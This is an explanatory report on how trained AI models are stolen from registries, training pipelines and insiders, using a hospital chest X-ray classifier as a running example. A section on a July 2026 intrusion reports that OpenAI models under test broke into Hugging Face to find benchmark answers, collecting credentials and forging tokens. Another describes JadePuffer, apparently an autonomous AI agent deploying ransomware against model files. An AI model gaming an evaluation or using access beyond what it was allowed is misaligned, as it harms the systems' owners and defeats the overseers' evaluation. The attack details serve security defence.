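# Theft of trained AI models from registries and deployment channels, and the misuse that follows

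## Trained models and the places that hold copies of them

A trained AI model is a set of computer files, and stealing one means copying those files without permission. The original stays in place and keeps working, so the owner may not notice the theft. The copy can give the thief the result of a great deal of work. Leading general-purpose models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a hospital's model may have been trained on X-rays from thousands of patients. Security specialists use the term "exfiltration" for the step in which files leave an organisation's systems.

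Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of this kind as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the risks of general-purpose AI. The research organisation RAND (2024) had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. These cases do not contradict the report, since they involved models from Meta and Mistral that appeared online through leaks rather than proven break-ins. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none have happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of never became public.

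### What is in the files

A model's weights are numbers that each set how strongly one value inside the model feeds into the next calculation. Training adjusts them until the model's outputs fit the data. RAND's study concentrates on the weights because they are the product of everything the developer spent on data, computing and research. Recreating them honestly means paying for all of that again, and RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has copied the weights needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), and the architecture, which is the layout of the calculations that use the weights. A thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

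A model consists of its weights and the code needed to use them, which loads the weights, prepares each input and runs the calculation. For ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, the documentation of the software library PyTorch specifies resizing each picture to 232 pixels, cutting out a central square of 224 pixels, rescaling the brightness values and then normalising them with a fixed mean and standard deviation for each colour channel. If a step is skipped, the same weights give worse answers. Settings like these make up the configuration, which in a hospital may also include the rules for which scans go to which model. A chatbot also has a system prompt, hidden instructions that the operator places before whatever the user types. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, warn health systems to keep passwords,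 access keys and patient data out of the system prompt, because users can get a model to repeat it.

The size of a model's weights file is the number of parameters (the individual weights) times the bytes used to store each one. ResNet-50 has 25,557,032 parameters. At four bytes each, they take up 102 million bytes, and PyTorch lists the file at 97.8 MB. At one byte each, they take up 25.0 MB. Medical researchers often start from ResNet-50. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, for example, uses it to sort chest X-rays into normal, viral pneumonia and COVID-19. So a hospital's chest X-ray classifier can plausibly have about 25 million parameters and take up about 100 MB.

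A general-purpose model can be much larger than the classifier. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters (NVIDIA, 2026). At two bytes per parameter, the file is 2 TB, or 20,000 times the size of the classifier's. At one byte it is 1 TB, and developers now use even less. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 stores 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which works out at about four and a half bits each. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its parameters on any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so a thief would need the whole file.

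RAND considers unauthorised copying easier to spot or prevent when a model is terabytes in size, though how much easier depends on transfer times. The 100 MB classifier lacks this protection because it is often smaller than a single CT examination, and hospitals transfer those all day.

### One classifier, from training to the X-ray machine

The classifier is produced by a training pipeline, the chain of data stores, code, machines and accounts used to train a model. The training data are X-rays labeled with diagnoses. During training, the code saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, so that the team can resume after a crash or go back to the version that scored best. Teams that check their results by cross-validation, which means training the model several times on different splits of the patients, can end up with a set of weights from every run.

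The team then files the chosen version in a model registry, which stores versions of trained models, records their origin and distributes them. Engineers usually deliver the model as a container image, a single bundle that runs the same way on any suitable machine. In *MHub.ai*, Nürnberg, Bontempi and colleagues (2026) packaged 30 published medical-imaging models this way, each with its weights, its code, the software libraries it depends on and the environment to run it in, so that outside researchers could run the models without setting up each one individually. If a confidential model were stolen in this format, the thief could skip that setup too.

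The next place that holds a copy is the serving system, the software and machines that load a model and answer users' requests. *Research-based clinical deployment of artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate MRI* describes a dedicated server installed inside the radiology department's firewall. The hospital's image archive (PACS, for picture archiving and communication system) sends scans to that server, which runs the packaged model on them. Some models run on the scanner itself. In April 2026 the US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2026), cleared a GE HealthCare algorithm that locates feeding tubes on X-rays and runs on the mobile X-ray machine. GE describes it as a self-contained module that can also run on PACS, on a hospital's own servers or in the cloud.

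The table shows the resulting number of full copies for one version of the classifier at one hospital with three X-ray machines, if the team kept only two checkpoints and made one backup. The numbers are illustrative.

| Place | What is there | Full copies |
|---|---|---|
| Training machine | Best checkpoint and last checkpoint | 2 |
| Backup of that machine | The same two files | 2 |
| Model registry | The approved version | 1 |
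| Store of container images | The bundle, weights included | 1 |
| Hospital server | The bundle on disk, the weights in memory | 2 |
| Three X-ray machines | The installed module | 3 |
| **Total** | | **11** |

The last checkpoint may differ slightly from the approved version, but the difference would hardly matter to a thief. The number of copies grows with the next release unless someone deletes the old ones. Security depends on the worst-guarded of the eleven copies, and RAND includes extra, less secure copies of sensitive data in its list of 38 ways to steal weights.

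Hospitals do not always know which model files they have. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that six Canadian hospitals have installed to run imaging models on site, with a registry that tracks each version. When the team audited the registry, several checkpoints were missing, and one model's fact sheet named the wrong type of scan. The audit found these problems before any of the affected models reached clinical display. But an audit that looks for expected files would not find a forgotten copy on an old training machine.

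Operators copy large models for a different reason, which is to keep up with demand. One machine can serve a hospital department, but a popular chatbot needs many, and each group of machines that answers requests has to hold all 2 TB across its chips. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to hide weights in the memory of graphics chips, notes that training tends to run on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters, while serving is spread across rented chips and shared data centres in many places. The checkpoint being served also stays the same across millions of requests, which gives an intruder a fixed target.

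### Reading, changing and querying

An intruder's options depend on which of three kinds of access they get. Someone who can read the model's files has white-box access, meaning they have the weights and can inspect everything inside the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes what this access allows auditors to do, and a thief could do the same things. They can mount stronger attacks on the model, study its inner workings and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. A thief does all of this on their own machines, where the model's owner can't monitor or limit it.

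Query access is the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but not its weights. A radiographer who gets a probability of pneumonia back from the classifier has query access, and so does anyone with a chatbot account. Query access is much weaker than having the weights, but Goh and colleagues point out that an outsider can still partly reconstruct a proprietary model by querying alone.

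The power to change the files need not come with the others. An account that can upload a new version to a registry might have no right to download the old ones, and the reverse is just as common. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two dangers in its table of threats. Under theft, it lists extraction through queries, leakage through side channels (indirect traces of a computation, such as its timing) and access to model files by insiders or through misconfigured storage. It lists a compromised registry under poisoning, because an attacker there can swap the model that everyone downstream loads. With the chest classifier, someone who reads the files harms the owner and perhaps the patients in the training data, while someone who alters them can harm patients who are later examined with the model.

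Presenting the US standards agency NIST's work on attacks against AI, Vassilev lists several capabilities an attacker may have: control of the training set, the source code or the model, and query access. NIST (2025) sets out the full taxonomy. An intruder in a training pipeline may gain several of these capabilities at once. RAND observes that few uses of a model require free read access to the full weights, so an organisation can let people use a model without letting them copy it.

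### Published models and stolen accounts

Anyone may download an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. In July 2026, Moonshot put Kimi K3 on the website Hugging Face for free download, fine-tuning and self-deployment (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). Downloading such a file is not theft, but using it can still break the licence. According to Willison, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. When considering security, RAND excludes published models because there is no longer any value in guarding a particular copy.

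That holds only for secrecy. A hospital that runs a published model still has to make sure nobody has altered it. And a hospital that fine-tunes one on its own records creates new, unpublished weights. The chest classifier, for example, starts from a network that is free to everyone, and the part worth stealing is what training on the hospital's X-rays added.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the risks of stolen weights to those of published ones, except that stolen weights may come without any mitigations. Stolen models are also likely to be better, since closed models are on average more capable than open ones.

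Stealing paid access to a model is different from stealing the model itself. Most companies sell their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs send requests, and they identify customers by access tokens, secret strings that let a person or program in without a password. A thief with a customer's token can query the model, run up the bill and perhaps read stored data, but does not get the model's files. The company can end this access by cancelling the token, but it has no way to cancel a copied file. Some tokens also open a registry or a development machine, and a thief can use those to reach the files themselves.

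Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, was breached twice in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a financially motivated criminal group first took billing details and access secrets. Later that month, intruders reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider and took datasets and other AI-related data.

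### Who wants them, and why hospitals are exposed

Criminals like those at Fireworks want something they can sell or use for extortion, while a competitor wants the product itself. *CloakLM* argues that a rival can serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost and so wipe out the original provider's advantage. This is slightly overstated for a 2 TB model, which needs a rack of expensive chips to run, but about right for a 100 MB one. Competitors may also try to copy a model's abilities without stealing its files. In September 2026, US agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, possibly with their government's knowledge, according to International Business Times UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026).

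The specialists RAND consulted disagreed about a good deal, but they shared a concern about insiders, who already have accounts. RAND's list of routes includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. States are the hardest attackers to keep out, and RAND puts their best-funded operations at the top of its five classes of attacker. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked a national strategy to deter state theft or sabotage as the most important item. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. Irregular does not sell government deterrence policy, however, so self-interest does not easily explain that ranking.

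RAND and Gekker and colleagues focus on the leading AI developers. The motives for stealing a hospital's classifier are more a matter of inference. Computing accounts for a small part of such a model's value; the scans and the experts who label them are scarcer. GE's tube-finding algorithm drew on over 12,000 images from 15 sources in North America, Europe and India, and five experts annotated its test images. A thief would get the benefit of that work but not the FDA clearance, and the lack of clearance would limit a stolen copy's price on the legal market.

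Hospitals have such models because they have the scans. UCSF's *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Reads Chest X-Rays Approved by FDA* describes how researchers at the University of California, San Francisco trained a detector for collapsed lungs on thousands of X-rays with the names removed. The detector then became part of a GE product. Privacy rules also often oblige health organisations to run language models locally, as Goh and colleagues note, and this keeps the weights on the hospital's own machines. On the PACS-AI platform, the images and weights stay in the building, and every run adds a record of the input, the output and what the clinician did with it. Some of those records, such as a doctor's corrections to an outline, can be used to train the next version. This arrangement protects privacy as long as the hospital's security holds, but it also means one intruder could reach the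 model, the patients' images and the training data for the next version.

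## Break-ins at model registries

A model registry has to distribute models, so its owner cannot block all access to it. The hospital with the chest classifier needs its registry to deliver the approved version only to its own server and X-ray machines. When registries fail at this, the software is often working as designed and gives the files to a stranger who holds a valid token, or to anyone who requests them.

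### How a registry controls access

The owner of a registry can first limit which networks may connect to it. If only machines inside the hospital can connect, an outsider has to get into the hospital's network first. The registry then checks who is connecting. People log in with a password and perhaps a second factor, such as a code on a phone, while programs present an access token. Finally, the registry checks whether that account may read the model (download a copy) or write to it (upload a new version). A careful hospital would let its server read the classifier but not write to it, and would give only the training team both permissions.

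Registries let accounts join organisations so that nobody has to set permissions person by person. Hugging Face, which hosts both private and public models and datasets, lets a company create an organisation page for its staff. Members get access to what their colleagues upload, so anyone who controls the membership list can decide who has access to the models.

A token works for anyone who has it, usually without a second factor, until it expires or someone cancels it. The damage from a lost token depends on its permissions, which may give read access to one model or, if the token belongs to an administrator, access to everything in the registry.

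### Tokens left in public code

Developers often paste a token into a program to get it working and later publish the program. Deleting the token from the current file does not help much, because GitHub, the website where many developers store and share code, keeps earlier versions. The cloud-security company Wiz searched for such leaks among the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. Its *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, found working secrets from 65% of those with a presence on GitHub. The researchers looked beyond the companies' main pages, at old versions, deleted copies of projects, logs of automated jobs and employees' personal accounts. One company had leaked a secret despite having no public code collections of its own and only 14 members on GitHub.

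The 65% covers secrets of every kind, many of which would not give access to a model. But at one company, which Wiz does not name, a single Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a project gave access to about 1,000 private models. Employees of the same company also leaked keys to Weights & Biases, a service for recording training runs, and those keys exposed the training data of many private models. Nearly half of Wiz's warnings to companies failed to arrive or got no reply, so a leaked token can keep working long after someone finds it.

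Container images leak tokens in much the same way. A developer copies a whole project folder into the image, including the settings file that holds passwords and keys, as Morag explains in Cloud Native Now. The security firm Flare scanned Docker Hub, a public store of container images, in November 2025. According to CyberMaterial's *Over 10000 Docker Images Leak Keys*, it found 10,456 images with at least one exposed key, and about 4,000 of the keys were for AI services.

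Most keys for AI services do not give access to model files, though. *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026) describes a later scan of Docker Hub by the security company Binarly, which tested the credentials it found and confirmed that 199 still worked, including 54 for OpenAI, 4 for Anthropic and 23 for Hugging Face. The OpenAI and Anthropic keys only allow queries. The Hugging Face tokens might give access to private weights, but Binarly's tests typically could not establish how much a credential allowed, so some of the 23 may give access to nothing of value. The 29 working GitHub tokens and 5 Amazon cloud keys could also lead to a model, though less directly. Flare and Binarly counted different things, so their figures do not show whether leaks are becoming more or less common.

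### Registries without a login

Some registries do not require a token. In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser report scanning every public IPv4 address (the older and still very common internet address format) for the security company Trend Micro. They were looking for container registries, which store packaged software and often the models inside it, and found 8,817 that were supposedly private but did not require a login.

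About 70% of them (6,259) also appeared to accept uploads. Oliveira and Fiser inferred this from how the registries answered different types of web request, without uploading anything. They compare this with the result of an independent researcher who placed harmless images in 3,719 of 4,569 open registries (81%), so the inferred share looks realistic. Upload permission matters mainly for tampering, and the relevant number for theft is the full 8,817 because a thief only needs to download.

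As part of the survey, Oliveira and Fiser analysed 3,579 registries in detail and found 480 AI-related images, compared with none in 2023. They extracted 1,453 different models from these images. Almost half were in ONNX, a format that lets a model trained with one software library run with another. ONNX files store the weights unencrypted, so anyone who downloads the image can read them. Some of the images came from companies that sell cities camera systems for recognising faces and spotting traffic violations. A hospital that packaged its chest classifier as a container image and left the registry open would expose the model in the same way.

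Registries that teams install by hand on rented cloud machines are especially prone to these mistakes, according to *Exposed Container Registries*, an earlier survey in which Trend Micro downloaded more than 20,000 images (over 9 TB). Oliveira and Fiser advise requiring a login from the start, even in test environments. A registry set up for a quick trial can easily end up holding real models.

Oliveira and Fiser write that they found the camera companies' open registries before any attacker exploited them. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure, because they list missing access logs among the common faults of registries, and without logs a stranger's download may leave no trace. More recent counts cover leaked keys rather than open registries, so it is also unclear whether the number of open registries has since risen or fallen from 8,817.

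### Flaws in registry software

An owner who switches on the login still depends on the software to enforce it. Researchers found several flaws in the access checks of MLflow, an open-source program that records training runs and keeps a registry of the resulting models. The flaws became public in 2026.

The simplest flaw was a default administrator password in one of MLflow's settings files. Wherever nobody had changed it, anyone who knew it could log in as administrator and run their own code on the server. According to Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), the maintainers learned of the flaw in October 2025 and the public in February 2026. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10 in its catalogue entry *CVE-2026-2635* (2026).

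MLflow also left whole groups of web addresses unprotected even with the login switched on. This affected one common way of running the server, up to version 3.9.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software. The unprotected addresses included functions for running jobs, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0545* (2026) explains that if the administrator had enabled these, outsiders could start and read jobs without an account. Vulners' *CVE-2026-2614* describes the flaw most directly useful to a thief, which let an outsider read any file on the server, including the model's weights if the owner kept them on the same machine.

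Another flaw let account holders overwrite other users' model files, because MLflow did not check permissions on one type of upload. OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* lists version 3.10.0 as the fix. The Zero Day Initiative lists 3.16.1 as the fix for the default password, so a server upgraded only to 3.10.0 would still have the default password flaw.

These records all describe weaknesses, not thefts. How much a weakness exposes depends a good deal on the network. A flaw that lets in any outsider is an emergency for a registry on the open internet. If only the hospital's own machines can connect, an intruder first needs a way into the hospital's network, though hospitals have plenty of other software with flaws that could provide one.

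### Fake organisation pages

Employees can also hand over a model without any fault in the software. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (5stars217, 2024) describes how the security researcher Adrian Wood, who wrote it under that pseudonym, got employees to do this on Hugging Face. Anyone could create an organisation there under any unused name, with any email address. Wood used the names of real companies and invited their employees. The invitations came from Hugging Face, so they looked official. Other employees found Wood's page while looking for their employer's and asked to join.

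Wood let them in and gave them permission to upload. Some then uploaded private models, and as the owner of the page he could read and replace all of them, according to PromptRiskDB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*. The database dates the case to August 2023 and classes it as an exercise. Wood was testing companies' defences and was mainly interested in planting malicious software in the models, but a thief would have needed only the uploads. He gives no success rate, but he calls the method the most effective he has found for getting a malicious model in front of people.

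Permissions don't help here, because the registry correctly gives the page's owner access to everything on the page. Checking who the owner is could help. Hugging Face verifies organisations, but people easily overlook a missing badge, and a program that downloads a model by name gets no sign of whether the organisation is verified, as Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* points out. Wood suggested requiring an email address that matches the company's web domain. Abandoned names are a related danger, because anyone can register them again and put a different model in the old place, as Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* describes.

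### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented break-in at a company that hosts models took place at Hugging Face in July 2026. A group of OpenAI models under test broke in, apparently to find the answers to a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), while it was still investigating whether the models had reached customers' data. It published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

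Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the intruder, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of them failed. The intruder could fail that often because each attempt took so little time. Not all of the activity took place at Hugging Face, which estimates that the intruder spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems.

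The intruder got in through the service that processes datasets. A dataset on Hugging Face can include a configuration file that specifies where its data are, and the intruder supplied one that pointed to files on the processing machine itself. Hugging Face restricted which web addresses a dataset could use, but the restriction did not cover local files, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The machine returned its own settings, including secrets and tokens. Later the intruder hid commands in a template that the software filled in automatically, and the machine ran them. The rules about who may read which model were never applied, because the intruder entered through a neighbouring service that had its own credentials.

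After gaining access to one machine, it collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud account and its clusters, which are groups of machines that engineers manage as a unit. It also obtained the key that Hugging Face used to sign internal identity tokens, so it could make valid tokens instead of stealing them. At 22:43 UTC on 11 July, a single stolen credential gave it administrator rights over several internal clusters. The credential belonged to a connector that the clusters shared, and someone had mistakenly given the connector's account far too many permissions during setup. According to noze's breakdown, 7,677 actions, 44% of the total, took place that day, a Saturday.

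Some defenses stopped parts of the attack. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a list of permitted connections kept the intruder out of one managed database, and that a security policy blocked a malicious script in the system that builds Hugging Face's software. Several monitoring tools also detected signs of the attack, but noze reports that the alerts did not get enough priority and that nobody put them together in time. Hugging Face says an AI system that connects such signals eventually revealed the break-in. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend coverage had been limited.

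The intruder could have reached much more than it is known to have taken:

| Part of Hugging Face | What the intruder could do | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Internal clusters | Act as administrator on several | It had captured credentials and a signing key |
| Internal network | Reach 181 devices with a captured key | It had used the network to explore further |
| Source code | Make changes | No unauthorised changes |
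| Dataset server's database | Read records | It had read data about search queries, with no sign of bulk copying |
| Customers' content | Open at least some datasets | It had opened five datasets |

The five datasets were the only customer content the intruder accessed, according to the timeline's summary, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The datasets' names and files suggest they held challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym. Hugging Face found no effect on customers' models or on any other datasets.

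This is good evidence against a large theft of models and weaker evidence against a small one. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that the lack of bulk copying in the logs does not prove that nothing left. The intruder sent its results out through Hugging Face's own programming interface and through datasets it had created there. A 2 TB file would be very conspicuous on that route, but a 100 MB classifier would be much less so. The findings also come from the victim, with contributions from OpenAI, and noze lists independent forensic confirmation among the matters still open after the timeline appeared.

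The intruder's aim probably limited the loss more than Hugging Face's defences did. It was looking for test answers, and it ran destructive commands on the cloud account only in a simulation mode, as Forlini reports. A thief looking for weights would have used the same administrator rights to search for the stores of private models. Whether those rights would have given access depends on how well Hugging Face separates the stores from the clusters.

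The stolen credentials posed a separate risk because they could keep working after the break-in ended. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the intruder had exposed, so cancelling only those would have left the rest working. Investigators found the others once they had worked out how the intruder had scrambled its traffic. They did this with an open-weight model on their own machines, after commercial models had refused to analyse the attack code. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials, began a wider replacement as a precaution, and advised its users to replace their access tokens too.

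## Theft through the training pipeline and by insiders

The intruder at Hugging Face got in through a service that processed other people's files and held its own credentials. Training pipelines contain many services like that. They load data and run code from outside, and they need the weights to do their work, so someone who controls one part of a pipeline can often copy models without accessing the registry. An employee who works on the pipeline may already have the access needed to do this.

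### What a training job is allowed to do

Suppose the hospital retrains its chest classifier overnight on a rented machine. The job loads the X-rays, starts from the published ResNet-50 weights, saves a checkpoint every hour and uploads the finished model to the registry. Nobody is there to type a password, so the job runs under a service account, an account for a program rather than a person. The account needs permission for each step, and a thief who gained access to it could use all of those permissions.

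| Step | Permission | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Load X-rays and labels | Read the data store | Copy patients' images |
| Download packages and starting weights | Connect to the internet | Bring in tools and perhaps send files out |
| Save and reload checkpoints | Write to and read from the model store | Copy or alter the weights |
| File the finished model | Upload to the registry | Replace the approved version |

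A training job needs permission to read checkpoints as well as write them, because it has to load the last one to resume after a crash. Teams also have a reason to grant more access than a job needs, since a missing permission can stop the job overnight, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until somebody abuses it. The easy solution is to use one powerful service account for every job.

All the code in the job then has that account's permissions, including code the hospital did not write. A training program typically relies on dozens of packages from public collections, and those packages depend on others. If one contains malicious code, the data store cannot distinguish that code's requests from the hospital's own.

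### Two flaws in Google's Vertex AI

In *ModeLeak*, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed how far such permissions can reach on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for training and running models. They described two flaws, which Google has since fixed. Google's cloud groups a customer's data, models and accounts into projects, and the researchers attacked their own test project.

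They began with custom training jobs, which let customers run their own code. The researchers packaged a back door as a container image and submitted it as a job. Once it was running, they had the permissions of the service account that Google assigned to such jobs by default. That account could read, change and delete everything in the project's file storage, read all the tables in its main database and list the other service accounts. Getting this access required only permission to create a custom job. The researchers also downloaded container images from Google's internal stores, though they could not work out how much they had exposed there.

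The other flaw involved a malicious model. The researchers took an ordinary model, changed the container image that runs it, and deployed the altered version. When Vertex AI started the model, they gained control of the machine running it. Their account there was read-only, and their attempts to create, change or delete things failed. But they could see the other models deployed in the same project, including other teams' models, and they downloaded all of them.

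They also got files that Google did not let customers download. Fine-tuning a language model on Vertex AI produced an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the base model behaves. The export button for these fine-tuned models was greyed out, but the read-only account could open the storage that held the adapters. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained for, so a thief would also need that model, which is easy to get if it is open-weight.

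*ModeLeak* describes a scenario in which an attacker uploads a malicious model to a public collection and an unsuspecting data scientist deploys it. In their test, the researchers deployed the model themselves and then carried out the copying. The paper describes no attack on a real customer. An attacker could plausibly get a data scientist to deploy such a model, though, given how easily Adrian Wood's fake company pages on Hugging Face attracted employees. A hospital that kept its chest X-ray classifier in the same project as a research group's experiments could have had the classifier stolen through an unrelated model.

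### Malicious packages

The best-documented recent case of malicious code in an AI package involves LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. A hospital might use it in a training pipeline to have a language model convert radiology reports into labels for the X-rays. On 24 March 2026, two LiteLLM releases containing malicious code appeared on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programs get their packages.

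Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the LiteLLM attack to a wider campaign by a group called TeamPCP. The campaign began on 19 March with Trivy, a tool developers use to scan software for security problems, and reached another package, telnyx, on 27 March. Security scanners are attractive first targets because many companies run them automatically on everything they build.

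Mercor was the first company to confirm that the LiteLLM attack had affected it (Hartman, 2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*). It supplies training data to AI developers, and its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A breach at such a company could expose what several competing developers are teaching their models.

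It is less clear what the intruders took. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* says the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data and published samples. The samples, none of which was a model, referred to workplace chat messages and what looked like support tickets, and came with two videos that supposedly showed Mercor's AI systems talking to contractors. Mercor's spokesperson would not say whether the claims were connected to the incident or whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' data.

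Hartman reports evidence that the intruders surveyed victims' cloud accounts after getting in. The campaign therefore still matters for model theft. A thief who wanted checkpoints would do the same, since a service account that can read a model store can usually list its contents too.

### Compute clusters without a login

Large training jobs run across many machines, which teams often coordinate with open-source software such as Ray. Ray's job interface does not check who submits a job, so anyone who can connect to it can run code on the cluster. This is safe only if the network blocks outsiders. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, which first described attacks on such clusters in March 2024, notes that a training cluster usually has access to datasets and models, either on its own disks or in remote storage.

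Oligo found hundreds of hacked clusters in that first wave, which it named ShadowRay. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers stole database passwords, access tokens (including some for Hugging Face) and data from AI systems in use. Many clusters ran with full administrator rights. Yet most of the clusters were infected with programs that mine cryptocurrency, so the attackers seem to have valued the chips more than anything stored on the clusters. According to PromptRiskDB, the intruders could have collected production models, but it does not report that they did. The stolen Hugging Face tokens may have been the greater danger, since one token can give access to many private models.

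Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* later counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the open internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. Oligo does not say that attackers had broken into all of them. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* reports that Oligo's researchers detected the new attacks in early November 2025. The attackers used the same weakness as before and turned the clusters into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that spreads by itself. They again wanted computing power, but someone looking for weights could have got in the same way.

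### Ransomware built for model files

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig caught an intruder that was interested in the models themselves. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes the intruder's ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that the criminal can demand payment for the key. Sysdig calls the attacker JadePuffer and believes it is an AI agent working largely by itself, partly because it corrects its mistakes so quickly. When its first attempt to get the ransomware onto the machine failed, it rewrote its scripts several times and had a working alternative in under five and a half minutes.

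JadePuffer got in through Langflow, a tool for building applications on top of language models, using a flaw that lets anyone run code without logging in. In May 2025, more than a year earlier, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the flaw as one that attackers were exploiting. Langflow servers often hold cloud credentials and keys for other AI services, and JadePuffer searched for these before turning to the ransomware.

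The ransomware looks for about 180 file types. Clark names 13 that hold models, including the usual formats for PyTorch checkpoints and the ONNX format that Trend Micro found in open registries. He names nine more for training data and related files. Many of the others are less specialised, such as Apple documents and stored passwords, so the list alone might only show that the criminals wanted to encrypt as much as possible. The program's help text is better evidence of intent. Its instructions for adding file types use adapters for fine-tuned models and an old format for language-model weights as examples, so whoever wrote them expected users to be looking for models.

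Clark estimates that rebuilding a fine-tuned business model costs $75,000 to $500,000, counting computing and engineers' time. The estimate comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks, and a good backup would make the loss much smaller. The hospital's backup of its training machine would save the classifier from JadePuffer, but it also gives a thief two more copies to find.

Sysdig saw no sign that JadePuffer copied any files out, and the ransomware has no code for doing so. Many ransomware groups now steal files before encrypting them and threaten to publish them, but JadePuffer threatened only the loss of the files. It is also unclear whether anyone lost a model, because Clark does not name a victim or say how many models were encrypted. He mentions that JadePuffer had read and understood text "planted" on the system, which suggests that the target was a decoy. The case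 is still good evidence that at least one criminal operation now singles out model files. An intruder who can find and encrypt a checkpoint could usually have copied it too.

### Insiders and the Linwei Ding case

An outsider has to find a flaw or steal a token to get permissions that many employees already have. At the hospital, the data scientists who train the classifier can read every checkpoint, and whoever manages the backups can read the backup copies. Copying a 100 MB file to a laptop may be a normal part of their work. Someone who writes the training code could also hide patients' data in the weights, so that the data leave with the model. A flaw like the one in Vertex AI's training jobs helps insiders most, since a junior engineer with permission to start a job could have used it to read the whole project.

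The most thoroughly documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He wrote software for the data centres where Google trains and runs its models. Prosecutors accused him of copying confidential files for more than a year while he was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. (xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has also sued over secrets that it says former employees took.)

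Ding took more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He did not take weights. Documents like these could help someone build a system for training models, but they don't provide a finished model as stolen weights would. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

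Google already had many of the usual protections. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) says that the company logged employees' file transfers, required a second factor at login and limited sensitive documents to staff whose jobs involved them. Ding's job involved such documents, and according to the indictment, he copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He did this with more than 1,000 files between May 2022 and May 2023. The conversion helped him avoid immediate detection, but it works much less well for a 2 TB file of weights than for documents.

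Google noticed only a later upload, which Ding made to another personal account on 2 December 2023 while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on 26 December. The Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which would be after he signed the statement.

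Three days after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself as the head of a Chinese company at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China. The logs had recorded the uploads, but nobody had a reason to check them until Google learned of the conference. A hospital that logs access to its models would have the same problem if nobody regularly checked the logs for unusual copying.

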